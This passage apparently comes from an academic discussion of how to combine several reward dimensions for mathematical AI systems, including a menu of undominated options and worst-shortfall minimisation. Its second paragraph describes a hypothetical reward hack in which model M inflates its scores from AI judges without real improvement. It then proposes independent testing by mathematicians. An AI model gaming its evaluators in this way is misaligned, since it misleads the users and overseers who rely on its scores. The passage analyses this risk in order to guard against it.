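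With a menu, the people who use the machines choose among them. Someone who wants a conjecture settled can pick M, and someone who wants to learn the subject can pick C. The separate rewards that Vamplew and colleagues recommend would suit this approach. But the menu could be very long, since most options may be undominated when there are many dimensions. It also postpones weighing the skills, because each user has to decide which ones matter for the task.

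All four objectives depend on accurate marks. Suppose that AI judges score theory-building and exposition, and M learns to get higher marks from them without getting any better, so that its marks rise from 3 and 2 to 7 and 6. M now passes every minimum, its worst shortfall is only 3, and it beats C under every weighting in the range. It also looks more attractive on the menu. Minimising the worst shortfall may be especially risky here, because it puts all the pressure on M's two weakest dimensions, which are also the hardest to measure. Skalse and colleagues recommend testing a system separately before using it, regardless of how its developers chose the reward. For exposition, such a test could simply involve giving M's explanations to mathematicians who had no part in its training and checking what they learned.
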